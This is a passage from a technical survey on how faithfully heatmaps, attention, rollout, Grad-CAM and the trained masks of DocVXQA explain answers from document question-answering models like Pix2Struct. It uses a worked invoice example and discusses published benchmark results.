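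RegionRAG also turns its map into regions directly. It keeps the patches that score above a threshold, groups those close together, and draws the smallest rectangle around each group. Li and colleagues passed these rectangles to an answering model in place of the full pages. With images limited to 512 by 512 pixels, accuracy on infographics rose from 46.9% to 63.2%, and on DocVQA from 70.2% to 71.2%. Part of the gain comes from magnification, because a small crop loses less detail than a whole page when both must fit the same limit. On infographics, accuracy with the crops was also higher than with the whole correct page, which gave 51.4%.

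Most of the advantage disappears with more detailed page images. Yuan, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *When Visually Rich Documents Meet Multi-Vector Retrieval for Region-level Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gave the answering model roughly five times as many image tokens per full page as Li and colleagues did. They also scored regions differently, adding each question token's similarity only to the region it matches best, so a region's total is its actual share of the page score. This avoids brightening patches that added nothing to the ranking, as the merged map tends to do.

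The answering model received the five highest-scoring regions from each of three pages. On infographics its ANLS was 0.693, against 0.691 with full pages. The score fell from 0.845 to 0.827 on DocVQA and from 0.632 to 0.597 on DUDE, a more varied collection of documents. Most of the losses came from questions about numbers in tables, where cropping had removed the row or column headers or separated them from the values. On our invoice, this would be like keeping "1,380.00" and discarding "Total due". The selection was also not very strict, because pages had only about seven to eleven stored vectors, including one for the whole page, so five regions were often half the page or more.

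### How far people agree about the evidence

An IoU of 0.5 is a harder target than it sounds, because human annotators average only about that when compared with each other. In *ViDoRe V3*, Loison, Macé and colleagues (2026) had people draw boxes around the evidence for questions about 26,000 pages of reports, manuals and other documents. When two or three people marked the same page for the same question, their average IoU was 0.50. They usually agreed on the relevant content, but some drew a tight box and others included its surroundings. For the invoice question, one person might mark the "Total due" line and another the whole block of three lines. Both choices are sensible, but their IoU is only about one third.

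The boxes in SciEGQA are more consistent because Yu and colleagues gave their annotators a strict definition and sent every pair of boxes with an IoU below 0.9 to a third person. A high score on SciEGQA partly reflects whether the OCR program follows the same definition. A mismatch may affect answering less than the IoU suggests. On 300 of the questions, one model answered 90.3% correctly when given the marked regions, 86.0% when given a layout program's blocks that substantially overlapped them, and 84.7% when given the full evidence pages.

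Loison and colleagues also asked two vision-language models to give the coordinates of their evidence. They scored the boxes with F1, which divides twice the shared area by the sum of the two areas. People scored 0.60 against each other, while Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B scored 0.089 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.065. The models had to produce coordinates themselves, sometimes over many pages, whereas Georgiou's method chose among ready-made regions on a page known to be correct, so the low scores don't establish that retriever maps locate evidence better than these models do.

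### Agreement with boxes and use by a model

Marked boxes record where people find the evidence, so a heatmap that agrees with them is plausible in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. This agreement can't show that an answering model used the same regions, and Georgiou's test did not involve an answering model. The crops in RegionRAG provide more direct evidence, because they show that the selected regions are often sufficient for an answer, but they don't show what the model would have relied on if it had seen the whole page.

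De Grandis, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *DocAttriBench*, identified evidence by its effect on a model. They covered one layout element at a time, such as a paragraph or a table, and measured how much less confident Qwen2.5-VL-7B became in the correct answer. They treated the element that lowered confidence the most when covered as the evidence. After they discarded weak and ambiguous cases, this element matched a human-drawn box in 98.9% of a sample of DocVQA questions.

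They repeated the masking with InternVL2.5, which had not been used to choose the elements. Covering the chosen element multiplied the probability of each answer token by about 0.49 on average, while covering a random one multiplied it by about 0.84. When InternVL2.5 was given only the chosen element, its confidence rose slightly.

In clear-cut cases, the regions people mark are largely the same as those a model needs, so agreement with marked boxes is stronger evidence that a similarity map highlights what the model needs. But the filtering removed many of the cases in which the two might differ, such as answers printed twice or evidence spread over several regions. Researchers could apply the same test to a similarity map by covering its highest-ranked region, then a random region of similar size, and comparing how much confidence the answering model loses each time.

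## Attention and gradient maps of the Pix2Struct answering model

Post-hoc maps come from the model that writes the answer, so they avoid a limitation of ColPali's maps, which come from a separate retriever. Souibgui and colleagues tried three standard kinds on Pix2Struct: raw attention, attention rollout and Grad-CAM. All three did badly when the researchers blanked out everything the map hadn't highlighted and asked the model the question again. It is less clear how much of the failure is due to the maps and how much to the test.

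### Raw attention from the last layer

Each of the 12 layers in Pix2Struct's decoder draws information from the patches through attention. For every patch $j$, a layer computes a score $s_j$ for how well the patch matches what the decoder needs for the next token. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$a_j=\frac{\exp(s_j)}{\sum_m \exp(s_m)}$$

The layer multiplies a vector from each patch by that patch's weight and adds up the results. It does this in several parallel units called heads for each token of the answer, so a single map for the answer has to combine the weights across heads and tokens.

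In an example with invented scores, the patch over "Total due" on the paper supplier's invoice scores 0 and the patch over "1,380.00" scores 2.2. Their weights are 1 / (1 + 9.03) = 0.10 and 9.03 / (1 + 9.03) = 0.90, so the map colours the number and leaves its label nearly dark.

These weights are part of the model's computation, but they are easy to overinterpret. A large weight on a vector close to zero adds almost nothing to the result. The weights also apply to embeddings in which 12 encoder layers have already mixed information from different patches.

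### Attention rollout

Rollout is an attempt to trace that mixing back to the original patches. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, start from the fact that each layer adds its attention output to the embeddings it received, through what is called a skip connection. They represent the skip connection by an identity matrix $I$, average the attention weights over the heads to get a matrix $W$, and give the two equal shares:

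$$A=0.5\,W+0.5\,I$$

Multiplying these matrices across the layers, $R=A_L A_{L-1}\cdots A_1$, gives an estimate of how much each original patch contributed to each final embedding.

Suppose the encoder has two layers, and in the first, the number's patch gives a weight of 0.6 to the label and 0.4 to itself. After averaging with the identity, these weights become 0.3 and 0.7, which form the bottom row of $A_1$ below. The top rows belong to the label's patch.

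$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.3&0.7\end{pmatrix}\quad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix}\quad A_2A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.78&0.22\\0.42&0.58\end{pmatrix}$$

By this estimate, 42% of the number's final embedding comes from the label. One way to extend the calculation to the answer is to multiply by the decoder's attention weights, which are 0.10 for the label and 0.90 for the number. The label's share of the answer is then 0.10 × 0.78 + 0.90 × 0.42 = 0.46 and the number's is 0.54, whereas raw attention gave the label 0.10.

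Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and measured the effect on the probability of the right answer. The rank correlation with these effects was 0.29 for last-layer raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. On a larger sentiment model, they compared the maps with gradients instead, and the correlations were only 0.09 and 0.13.

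They warn that the method rests on many simplifying assumptions. One is that attention and the skip connection contribute equally, when a real layer may pass on most of its input unchanged. The more recent *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) is also careful, treating rollout as a description of propagation through attention, not of how the embeddings evolve.

Rollout also doesn't take into account which output the model chose. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that in an image classifier it gives the same map whichever class scores highest. In text generators, rollout is also biased towards early tokens, because the decoder usually can't attend to later ones. When *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to generative models that process images and text in one decoder, large artefacts appeared on the last two image patches.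 Pix2Struct has a separate encoder for the page, which can attend to later patches, so this artefact shouldn't arise there.

### Grad-CAM, and an answer of several tokens

Grad-CAM uses gradients to decide which of the model's internal features matter for an output. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it for convolutional networks, an older type of image model in which each feature forms a grid of values over the picture, called a feature map. If $F^k_j$ is the value of feature $k$ at position $j$, and $y$ is the score of the output to explain, Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all $Z$ positions:

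$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_j\frac{\partial y}{\partial F^k_j}$$

It then adds up the feature maps with these weights and sets negative totals to zero:

$$L_j=\max\left(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k F^k_j\right)$$

Here is an invented case with two features and three patches:

| | "Total due" | "1,380.00" | Blank margin | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1, value | 1 | 4 | 0 | |
| Feature 1, gradient | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
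| Feature 2, value | 1 | 1 | 3 | |
| Feature 2, gradient | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Weighted sum | 0.2 | 1.4 | −0.6 | |
| Grad-CAM | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0 | |

Selvaraju and colleagues keep only the positive values because negative values in a photograph probably belong to other objects, and their maps located objects less well without this step. On an invoice, removing the negative values hides any evidence that counts against the answer.

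Pix2Struct has no convolutional feature maps. The nearest equivalent is one of the 768 numbers in each patch embedding, taken across all patches on the page. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over positions, which is riskier here than in a convolutional network because the decoder may use the same feature in opposite ways at different positions. If increasing the feature at the total would raise the score of "1,380.00" and increasing it at the subtotal would lower the score by the same amount, the two gradients cancel. Grad-CAM then gives the feature zero weight, even though it affects the score in both places.

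The score $y$ can be any quantity with a gradient, including the score of a word in a caption. An answer such as "1,380.00" has several tokens, each with its own score, so Souibgui and colleagues computed a Grad-CAM map for each token and aggregated the maps. They suspect that this blurred the result, which is plausible. Once the decoder has produced "1,380", it can probably produce ".00" with little information from the page, so the last token's map may be mostly noise. If each map is rescaled before they are combined, that noise gets as much weight as the map for the earlier digits.

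### Asking again with only the highlighted pixels

For each method, Souibgui and colleagues blanked out the parts of the page that fell below a threshold on the map, then scored the new answer against the correct one. They included a ColPali map as a fourth baseline.

| Map | Threshold | DocVQA: page visible | Accuracy | ANLS | PFL-DocVQA: page visible | Accuracy | ANLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
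| Raw attention | 0.05 | 38% | 0.34 | 0.46 | 27% | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Raw attention | 0.10 | 20% | 0.20 | 0.32 | 17% | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Raw attention | 0.25 | 8% | 0.07 | 0.13 | 9% | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Raw attention | 0.50 | 4% | 0.03 | 0.08 | 5% | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Rollout | 0.01 | 4% | 0.03 | 0.07 | 3% | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Rollout | 0.00001 | 7% | 0.06 | 0.11 | 5% | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 18% | 0.01 | 0.05 | 16% | 0.00 | 0.03 |
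| ColPali | 0.50 | 23% | 0.38 | 0.50 | 18% | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| None (original Pix2Struct) | – | 100% | 0.56 | 0.68 | 100% | 0.80 | 0.92 |

The best result came from the mask that DocVXQA learns in training, which the next section covers.

Souibgui and colleagues conclude that rollout performs poorly overall, but it did about as well as raw attention when similar amounts of the page were visible. With 4% visible, both scored 0.03 on DocVQA. Rollout scored 0.06 with 7% visible, and raw attention scored 0.07 with 8%. Rollout was not tested at 20% or 38%, where raw attention scored higher than it did at 8%. Low visibility does not explain Grad-CAM's low score, since it got 0.01 with 18% of the page visible and raw attention got 0.20 with 20%.

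ColPali's lead over the other baselines is hard to interpret because Souibgui and colleagues gave it the answer along with the question. It could therefore highlight the answer by matching the text, which is easier than retrieving it from the question alone.

### How far the test itself explains the low scores

The masked pages went to what the paper calls "our fine-tuned Pix2Struct", apparently the version trained together with DocVXQA's masks. If so, the answering model was trained on masks from only one of the methods being compared. This version is also less accurate than the original on full pages, scoring 0.51 on DocVQA and only 0.57 on PFL-DocVQA. Those scores would then be the fairer upper limits for accuracy on masked pages, and some of the accuracy lost on invoices would have been lost before any masking.

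Scoring against the correct answer can make a faithful map fail the test. The original Pix2Struct gets 44% of the DocVQA questions wrong by exact match. If it is asked for the total and answers with the subtotal, "1,150.00", a faithful map highlights the subtotal. The model then gives the same answer from the masked page, as sufficiency requires, but the test counts this as a failure. Comparing the new answer with the model's earlier answer would fix this.

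Thresholds are another difficulty. They ranged from 0.5 for Grad-CAM to 0.00001 for rollout, and the same threshold can favor one map and disadvantage another. An insertion curve doesn't need a threshold. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains, one starts from a baseline such as a blurred image, restores the features from highest-scoring to lowest, and plots the model's prediction as they are restored. If the map is faithful, the curve should rise early.

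Before masking, Souibgui and colleagues also removed background patches, drew boxes around connected highlighted areas, and kept the three boxes with the highest scores. They applied these steps to every method, but chose to keep three boxes after trying different numbers on their own masks. A map with highlights scattered over many small spots could lose evidence this way.

Masking also creates unusual input, and Indrehus and colleagues ran a control for this problem while developing CoExVQA. When they kept only the true answer region visible, they got an ANLS of 0.54, against 0.77 for their baseline with the full page. When they cropped to the same region and enlarged it, the score was 0.87. The crop lacks the same context as the masked page, so missing context can't explain the difference between them. The problem must be the small text on an otherwise blank page, which is either unfamiliar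 to the model or hard to read, especially with CoExVQA's large patches.

Masking alone can therefore remove much of the model's accuracy, but probably not all of it. Raw attention had an ANLS of 0.08 with 4% of the page visible, far below the 0.54 that Indrehus and colleagues got from the answer region alone. The two experiments used different models and patch sizes, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the smallest attention masks often missed the answer or cut through it. This is hard to reconcile with Souibgui and colleagues' explanation that these maps concentrate too narrowly on the answer. If they did so reliably, the answer should have stayed visible more often.

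For at least one question, the masks from every method except Grad-CAM left enough of the page for the model to answer correctly. The question was "What is the total amount?" and the answer was "$180,000".

### A better result for attention in 2026

*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) made a much broader comparison, testing 13 explanation methods on four models and eight document datasets, including DocVQA. The methods with the best average ranks for faithfulness were occlusion (covering parts of the input and measuring the effect), raw attention, feature ablation (a similar method without a sliding window) and integrated gradients. Simple gradient methods came last on most measures. Rollout's results varied, and Grad-CAM wasn't included.

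Several differences could explain why attention did so much better here. The models work from OCR text, so each attention weight belongs to a word rather than to a square of the image that may cut through two lines. They answer DocVQA questions by picking the start and end of a passage, so there are no maps for generated tokens to combine. Saifullah and colleagues also measured the effect on the model's own predicted answer, right or wrong, which seems especially important because it tests faithfulness.

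To address the unfamiliar-input problem, they also replaced random parts of the input with different fillers and chose the filler that hurt performance least. They reasoned that extra damage probably comes from strange input, not lost information. For images, the mean colour generally did less damage than random values. A similar check on Pix2Struct could show how much of the loss depends on the colour used to blank out the page.

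Occlusion's win is a little less impressive than it sounds, because the faithfulness tests also remove parts of the input and use the same fillers. Raw attention doesn't have this advantage, so its high rank is more surprising. But the ranks combine all the tasks, most of which aren't question answering, and a high rank means only that the other methods did worse.

### The "Camel" example

One question in the DocVXQA paper is which cigarette the slogan "Pleasure to burn since 1913" belongs to, and Pix2Struct correctly answers "Camel". The last layer's attention map broadly highlights the places where the answer appears on the page but doesn't show why the model gave it. Souibgui and colleagues regard this as a typical weakness of attention maps.

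The map could still be an accurate picture of the last layer. By then the decoder may have little left to do except copy the name. Since Pix2Struct's encoder also receives the question, it could already have connected the slogan in the question with the slogan on the page, and that slogan with the brand. If so, the embeddings of the "Camel" patches already contain the connection, and a map of the last layer can't show it.

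The model may also have answered without using the printed slogan. It might have learned the slogan in training, or picked the most prominent cigarette brand on the page. Covering the printed slogan while leaving it in the question would help to separate these possibilities.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers argued about the same problem in text models well before anyone raised it for document pages. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied models with a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of importance, and changing it should change the prediction.

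Jain and Wallace found that attention weights did not consistently agree with gradients, and that changing the weights did not consistently change the model's output. The rank correlation between attention and gradients was about 0.37 on film reviews and 0.20 on questions about news articles. In one negative review, the original attention fell on the word "waste", but other weights that emphasised "was" gave virtually the same output. Shuffling the weights at random also often made little difference.

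Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace's alternative attention weights were artificial. Jain and Wallace had searched for them separately for each text, while a real model computes its weights for all texts with one set of trained parameters. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

Their experiments partly supported both sides. On one set of news articles, a model with equal weights on every word scored 0.960, almost the same as the 0.964 with learned attention, so that task could not test attention. They also trained whole models to imitate the original predictions with different attention, and succeeded on several datasets, although the weights differed less than those of Jain and Wallace. But when they used the weights to guide a simpler model that sees each word in isolation,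 the original weights usually helped much more, so learned attention had evidently captured some information about which words matter. On film reviews, the simpler model scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones.

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention counts as explanation depends on the kind of explanation one wants, plausible or faithful. That is right, but their evidence doesn't show that a particular attention map is faithful.

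How much of this carries over to Pix2Struct is uncertain, because Jain and Wallace didn't test models that generate text. Their explanation for the weak correlations, that the encoder mixes information between words before attention applies, is the most likely to carry over, since Pix2Struct's 12 encoder layers do a great deal of mixing. With a simple encoder that doesn't mix words, the correlation on film reviews rose to about 0.65. The shuffling result probably carries over less well. Wiegreffe and Pinter observe that shuffling was much less successful on the news questions, which have many possible answers, than on yes-or-no classification. A model that has to copy "1,380.00" from a page full of numbers presumably depends even more on attending to the right place.

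Saifullah and colleagues found that, for document models, raw attention outranked most methods designed to produce faithful importance scores. Their results weaken, for these models, a fair challenge from 2020, when *The elephant in the interpretability room* questioned why anyone who wants such scores would use attention instead of those methods.

### Maps from models with random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test that needs no marked evidence or masked pages. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, from the output layer down, and redrew the map at each stage. A map that hardly changes can't explain what the network learned. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

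Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test of randomizing the model's weights. Guided backpropagation, a popular method that produces crisp outlines, gave almost the same maps when all the weights were random. Those maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without any training. Maps from some other methods changed numerically but still looked convincing, particularly on images with an empty background, such as handwritten digits. Document pages are also mostly empty, so a map that only highlights ink could easily be mistaken for one that highlights the relevant text.

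Later work has made the test harder to interpret. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's outcome depends on the data and the task, and that guided backpropagation passes a modified version of it. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Binder and colleagues that similarity scores can stay high after randomisation because some of the input's structure remains.

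Several 2026 papers have applied the test to vision transformers, which include Pix2Struct's encoder. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026), maps from pretrained transformers generally changed a lot when the weights were randomised. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), the result depended heavily on the measure. The model's built-in map seemed clearly to fail the test by cosine similarity, which was 0.963 after randomisation, but only 10.9% of the top tenth of patches were still the same, close to the 10% expected by chance. A version of rollout that includes gradients had a similarity of nearly 1, although its ranking of patches also deteriorated.

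*Playing the network backward* and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* both stress that passing is a minimum requirement. Grad-CAM passed in 2018 but reached only 0.01 on DocVQA in 2025.

Anyone running this test on Pix2Struct would need to account for blank areas of the page. Suppose print covers a third of the patches, and the top tenth of all patches in each of two maps falls at random among the printed ones. The two sets would overlap by about 30%, three times the usual chance level, even if neither map reflected the question. Comparing the rankings of printed patches only would remove this effect.

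## DocVXQA, a model that answers from a masked page

DocVXQA uses its relevance map to answer: it hides the regions of the page that score low and answers from the rest. Pix2Struct never uses its attention map, so that map can misrepresent the model without changing any answer. Souibgui and colleagues presented DocVXQA at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025, and wrote in a plain-language summary that it "shows why it gave that answer". The masking guarantees only that the model answered from the regions left visible, which doesn't fully explain why it gave that answer.

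### Two passes through one network

DocVXQA starts from the base version of Pix2Struct, a 282-million-parameter model already trained to answer DocVQA questions. Souibgui and colleagues add a small network called the mask head and run every question through the model twice.

In the masking pass, the encoder and decoder process the full page and the question. The mask head then gives each patch a score between 0 and 1, based on the patch's embedding, its position on the page and the decoder's attention to it.

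In the answering pass, the model multiplies the page image by these scores, so patches that score 1 stay unchanged and patches that score 0 disappear. The same encoder and decoder then process the masked image with the same question to produce the answer. Training adjusts the encoder, the mask head and the output layer that produces the text, but leaves the decoder fixed.

For the question "What is the total amount due?", a good mask of the paper supplier's invoice would keep the "Total due" line and erase the table and the supplier's name. It might not erase the VAT line, because each of the 1,024 patches that Indrehus and colleagues list for DocVXQA would cover about 8 mm square on an A4 sheet, so one patch could cover parts of both lines.

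During training the scores are fractions, so a patch with a score of 0.1 is faint, but a network may still be able to read it. For the published results, Souibgui and colleagues applied a threshold to the map, which makes every region either fully visible or blank. Faint text therefore can't have inflated those results, but it may have lowered them if the model learned to rely on text that the threshold later removed.

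### The information bottleneck

The training loss comes from an idea called the information bottleneck. One looks for a compressed version of the input that keeps what predicts the output and discards everything else. In DocVXQA, the compressed version is the masked page $X\odot M$, where $X$ is the page and $M$ the mask. With $Y$ for the answer, the aim is

$$\min_M\ \beta\, I(X;\,X\odot M)-I(X\odot M;\,Y)$$

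Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, in bits. The left-hand term penalizes all the information the mask lets through, the right-hand term rewards information that helps with the answer, and $\beta$ sets their relative weight.

Suppose the invoice contains eight amounts, each equally likely to be the answer. The uncertainty is 3 bits, since $2^3=8$. A masked page that shows "1,150.00" and "1,380.00" without their labels narrows the choice to two, so it supplies 2 bits. Adding the labels "Subtotal" and "Total due" supplies the third bit.

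But a mask that shows only "1,380.00", without its label, also supplies all 3 bits. The model chose among the eight amounts in the masking pass, and the mask conveys that choice to the answering pass by hiding the other seven. Showing "Total due" as well would reveal more of the page without adding information by this measure, so the bottleneck does not favour showing the evidence for an answer over showing the answer.

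### From the theory to a loss that trains

The right-hand term is easy to handle. Mutual information with the answer equals the uncertainty before seeing the masked page minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards:

$$I(X\odot M;\,Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X\odot M)$$

The data fix $H(Y)$, so only the remaining uncertainty can change. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for text generators, is an upper limit on this remaining uncertainty. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, so it is 1 bit if the probability is 0.5 and 0.15 bits if it is 0.9. Training on cross-entropy therefore pushes the mask towards regions from which the model can answer.

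The left-hand term caused trouble. Choi, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DIB-X*, had estimated it directly for a model that classifies images, using handwritten digits and two sets of marine monitoring data. Changkyu Choi is also one of DocVXQA's authors. The estimate compares all pairs of images in a training batch and collects the similarities in a matrix, scaled so that its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ add up to 1. The entropy of the batch is then

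$$H_\alpha=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log_2\sum_i\lambda_i^\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is a setting that controls how much the largest eigenvalues dominate. For $n$ identical images the entropy is 0, and for $n$ images with nothing in common it is $\log_2 n$. Combining the entropies of the original and masked images gives the mutual information.

Souibgui and colleagues tried this kind of estimate on document pages but could not get it to work, despite extensive experiments. They suspect that it is too sensitive to its settings when the images are large. Small batches may be another reason. The final training used five pages per batch, which limits the estimate to at most $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3 bits, however much text the masks leave visible, so it may hardly distinguish a mask that keeps one line from one that keeps half the page.

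They replaced the estimate with a penalty on the mask itself, which adds up the scores of all patches and the differences between neighbouring patches:

$$P(M)=\sum_j M_j+\sum_{j,k\ \text{adjacent}}|M_j-M_k|$$

Four fully visible patches add 4 to the left-hand sum wherever they are. If they are scattered, each has four blank neighbours, which adds 16. In a two-by-two block they have only eight blank neighbours in total, which adds 8. The penalty is therefore lower for small, compact regions. A row of four adds 10, so the penalty is slightly higher for a region shaped like a line of text than for a block.

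This penalty measures area rather than information. A margin that is blank on every page carries no information, so the bottleneck would not penalize it, but this loss penalizes it as much as an equally large row of digits. The bottleneck motivates the terms of the loss, but the trained model doesn't solve the original bottleneck problem.

Masks trained this way tended to cover only the answer. To get more context, Souibgui and colleagues added a question prior: ColPali's heatmap $M_p$ for the same page and question. The complete loss is

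$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{CE}(Y,\hat Y)+\beta\,P(M)+\gamma\,\mathrm{MSE}(M_p,M)$$

where CE is the cross-entropy of the model's answer $\hat Y$ and MSE is the mean squared difference between the two maps. The weights are $\beta=5$ and $\gamma=0.5$. ColPali appears only in the loss, so the finished model should be able to run without it.

In DIB-X, Choi and colleagues had already used a term of this kind, which they call interactivity, to draw explanations towards established knowledge of the field. DocVXQA replaces that knowledge with the output of a page retriever, ColPali. Souibgui and colleagues write that ColPali's maps often fail to match human intuition, and they treat the maps as a starting point for training to refine.

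### What each part of the loss contributes

Souibgui and colleagues trained the model with one, two and all three parts of the loss, and tested it on DocVQA:

| Parts of the loss | Page visible | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | all | 0.51 |
| Answer and sparsity | 2% | 0.19 |
| Answer, sparsity and ColPali prior | 23% | 0.38 |

With the answer loss alone, the mask keeps the whole page visible, because hiding any of it could hurt the answer and earns no reward. Adding the sparsity penalty shrinks the visible area to 2% of the page and reduces accuracy by well over half. Adding the prior then recovers a good part of the lost accuracy, but makes the visible area more than ten times as large.

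The 2% mask scored much higher than raw attention from Pix2Struct's last layer, which reached only 0.03 with 4% of the page visible. The comparison favors DocVXQA because the answering network had trained with its kind of mask, but the gap is large. The 2% mask also doesn't depend on ColPali, so it is arguably the paper's best evidence of where the model finds its answers.

Souibgui and colleagues say the score dropped to 0.19 because of overfitting, with the mask leaving out context that the model needs on new pages. That may be part of the reason, but masking itself also lowers accuracy. When Indrehus and colleagues left only the true answer region visible as a control, accuracy was 0.28. Even a mask that always included the answer might therefore not have scored much above 0.19.

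The comparison in the table is also confounded, because the prior both adds information from ColPali and makes the mask bigger. A bigger mask might help simply because it misses the answer less often. Separating the two effects would require a mask trained without the prior but with a weaker sparsity penalty, so that it also kept about 23% of the page. The timing of the penalty could matter too. In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) train a mask and a predictor together with a very similar loss. They report that too much weight on sparsity early in training can trap the model in a poor solution, so they raise the weight gradually. The same problem could explain a mask that collapsed to 2% under a fixed weight.

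### Results against ColPali's own map

Souibgui and colleagues included a baseline that skips the training and masks the page directly with ColPali's map, the prior used in DocVXQA. On DocVQA, both methods had an exact-match accuracy of 0.38 with 23% of the page visible. DocVXQA had a higher ANLS, at 0.54 against 0.50, but ANLS also gives credit for a wrong but similar amount.

A tie is weak evidence of which map is better, because each method had an advantage. ColPali received the answer along with the question, and the answering network had apparently trained with DocVXQA's masks.

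On the invoices of PFL-DocVQA, DocVXQA was clearly ahead of ColPali, with an accuracy of 0.43 against 0.28 and an ANLS of 0.66 against 0.39. Invoices suit a trained mask because the same suppliers and fields recur, so the mask head can learn where a given supplier prints the total, while ColPali had no such training.

On both datasets, the trained network kept about three quarters of its full-page accuracy when it saw only the masked page. On invoices, training it to handle both masked and full pages had already lowered accuracy by 0.23, and masking then lowered it by another 0.14. Souibgui and colleagues describe the drop from this training as slight, which fits DocVQA, where it was 0.05, but not the invoices.

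### Context that the answer may not need

The paper's title describes the explanations as "context-aware", and the maps do tend to include labels and headings as well as the answer. However, training with this loss could produce such maps even if the answering pass made no use of the context.

Consider a patch whose visibility makes no difference to the answer, such as the words "Total due" when "1,380.00" is the only amount in view. Cross-entropy then has no influence on the patch's score $m$, which leaves the prior and the sparsity penalty. If smoothness is ignored, training should settle on the $m$ that minimises

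$$\gamma(m-p)^2+\beta m,\qquad\text{which is}\qquad m=\max\left(0,\ p-\frac{\beta}{2\gamma}\right)$$

where $p$ is ColPali's value for the patch. (The weights here are per patch, so the published values don't carry over unless both terms are averaged in the same way.) With invented weights of $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, the score is ColPali's value minus 0.2. A label with a ColPali value of 1 gets 0.8 and stays visible at a threshold of 0.7. An address with a value of 0.1 gets 0 and vanishes. So wherever the answer doesn't depend on a patch, the map is a dimmed copy of ColPali's.

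The best available evidence suggests that the answering pass often doesn't depend on context. When Indrehus and colleagues gave their retrained Pix2Struct the enlarged crop of the true answer region, it reached an accuracy of 0.78 with next to no context. A model given only "1,380.00" can read it out. Context helps in finding that number among the others, and DocVXQA does this in the masking pass, which processes the whole page and produces no map of what it used.

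Souibgui and colleagues come close to this point when they warn that a model tends to return any lone number as the total. They give this as a reason to prefer DocVXQA's broader masks, and it is a good reason for a reader who wants to check the answer. But if the warning is right, the model may not be using the label beside the number, and a correct answer from the masked page is no evidence that it is.

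One example in the paper suggests that the prior can make the model answer differently from the masked page than from the full page. The question asks for the delivery point on a form, which is "phipps bend". The version trained without the prior answered "philips bank" from both pages. The version trained with it answered "miops Reid" from the full page and "shipping pound" from the masked one. All four answers are wrong, but only the mask trained without the prior was sufficient, meaning that it preserved the model's answer.

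The prior also locates relevant content only roughly. Indrehus and colleagues examined unprocessed maps from two models related to ColPali. For ColQwen2.5, the top 30% of patches contained 30% of the answer area on average, the same as a random choice would. For the smaller ColSmol, the figure was 42%. Dimming blank areas and cutting off the page's border raised these figures to 74% and 78%, although neither step uses the question. They note that covering the answer is only a minimum check, because relevant text can lie elsewhere. Still, much of what a mask picks up by imitating such a map will depend more on where the print is than on the question. They write that the role of DocVXQA's mask "remains ambiguous", since it may mark what is broadly relevant to the question rather than where the answer is.

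One useful experiment would be to blank out only the context in a finished mask, or to change the visible "Total due" to "Subtotal", and see whether the answer changes. Another would be to retrain DocVXQA with a different retriever as the prior. If parts of the map stayed the same, that would be evidence that they came from the model and not the retriever.

### What the masking pass can conceal

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes the general problem for text models that select some words and then predict from those words alone. Researchers usually call such models faithful because the predictor doesn't receive the unselected words. Jacovi and Goldberg object that the selector may already have determined the answer, in which case the model actually predicts, selects, and then predicts again.

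In their invented example, a film review reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, but it has also learned to pick the kind of words people highlight, so it passes on "disappointed". The predictor then outputs "negative". Both components work as described, but the answer is based on "Iran" rather than the highlighted word.

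DocVXQA fits this pattern, with ColPali in the role of the people. Suppose the masking pass identifies the paper supplier from the coloured band and the ruled lines, but the mask shows the printed name because ColPali matches it. The answering pass then reads the name from the page. The map correctly shows what the answering pass used, but it doesn't show that the masking pass relied on the band and lines. The mask head also receives the decoder's attention from the masking pass as an input, so it can use whatever the model has already worked out about the answer when choosing the mask.

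The shape of the mask could also encode the answer. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, showed that a selector and predictor trained together can encode the prediction in the selection. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) describes a selector that used the pattern of visible pixels to encode which handwritten digit it had recognised. Jacovi and Goldberg looked for traces of this in existing text models by training a new classifier on the highlighting pattern alone. For one model of film reviews, the classifier guessed the verdict correctly 69% of the time, where chance is 50%. As they acknowledge, this shows only that the model could have used the pattern, not that it did.

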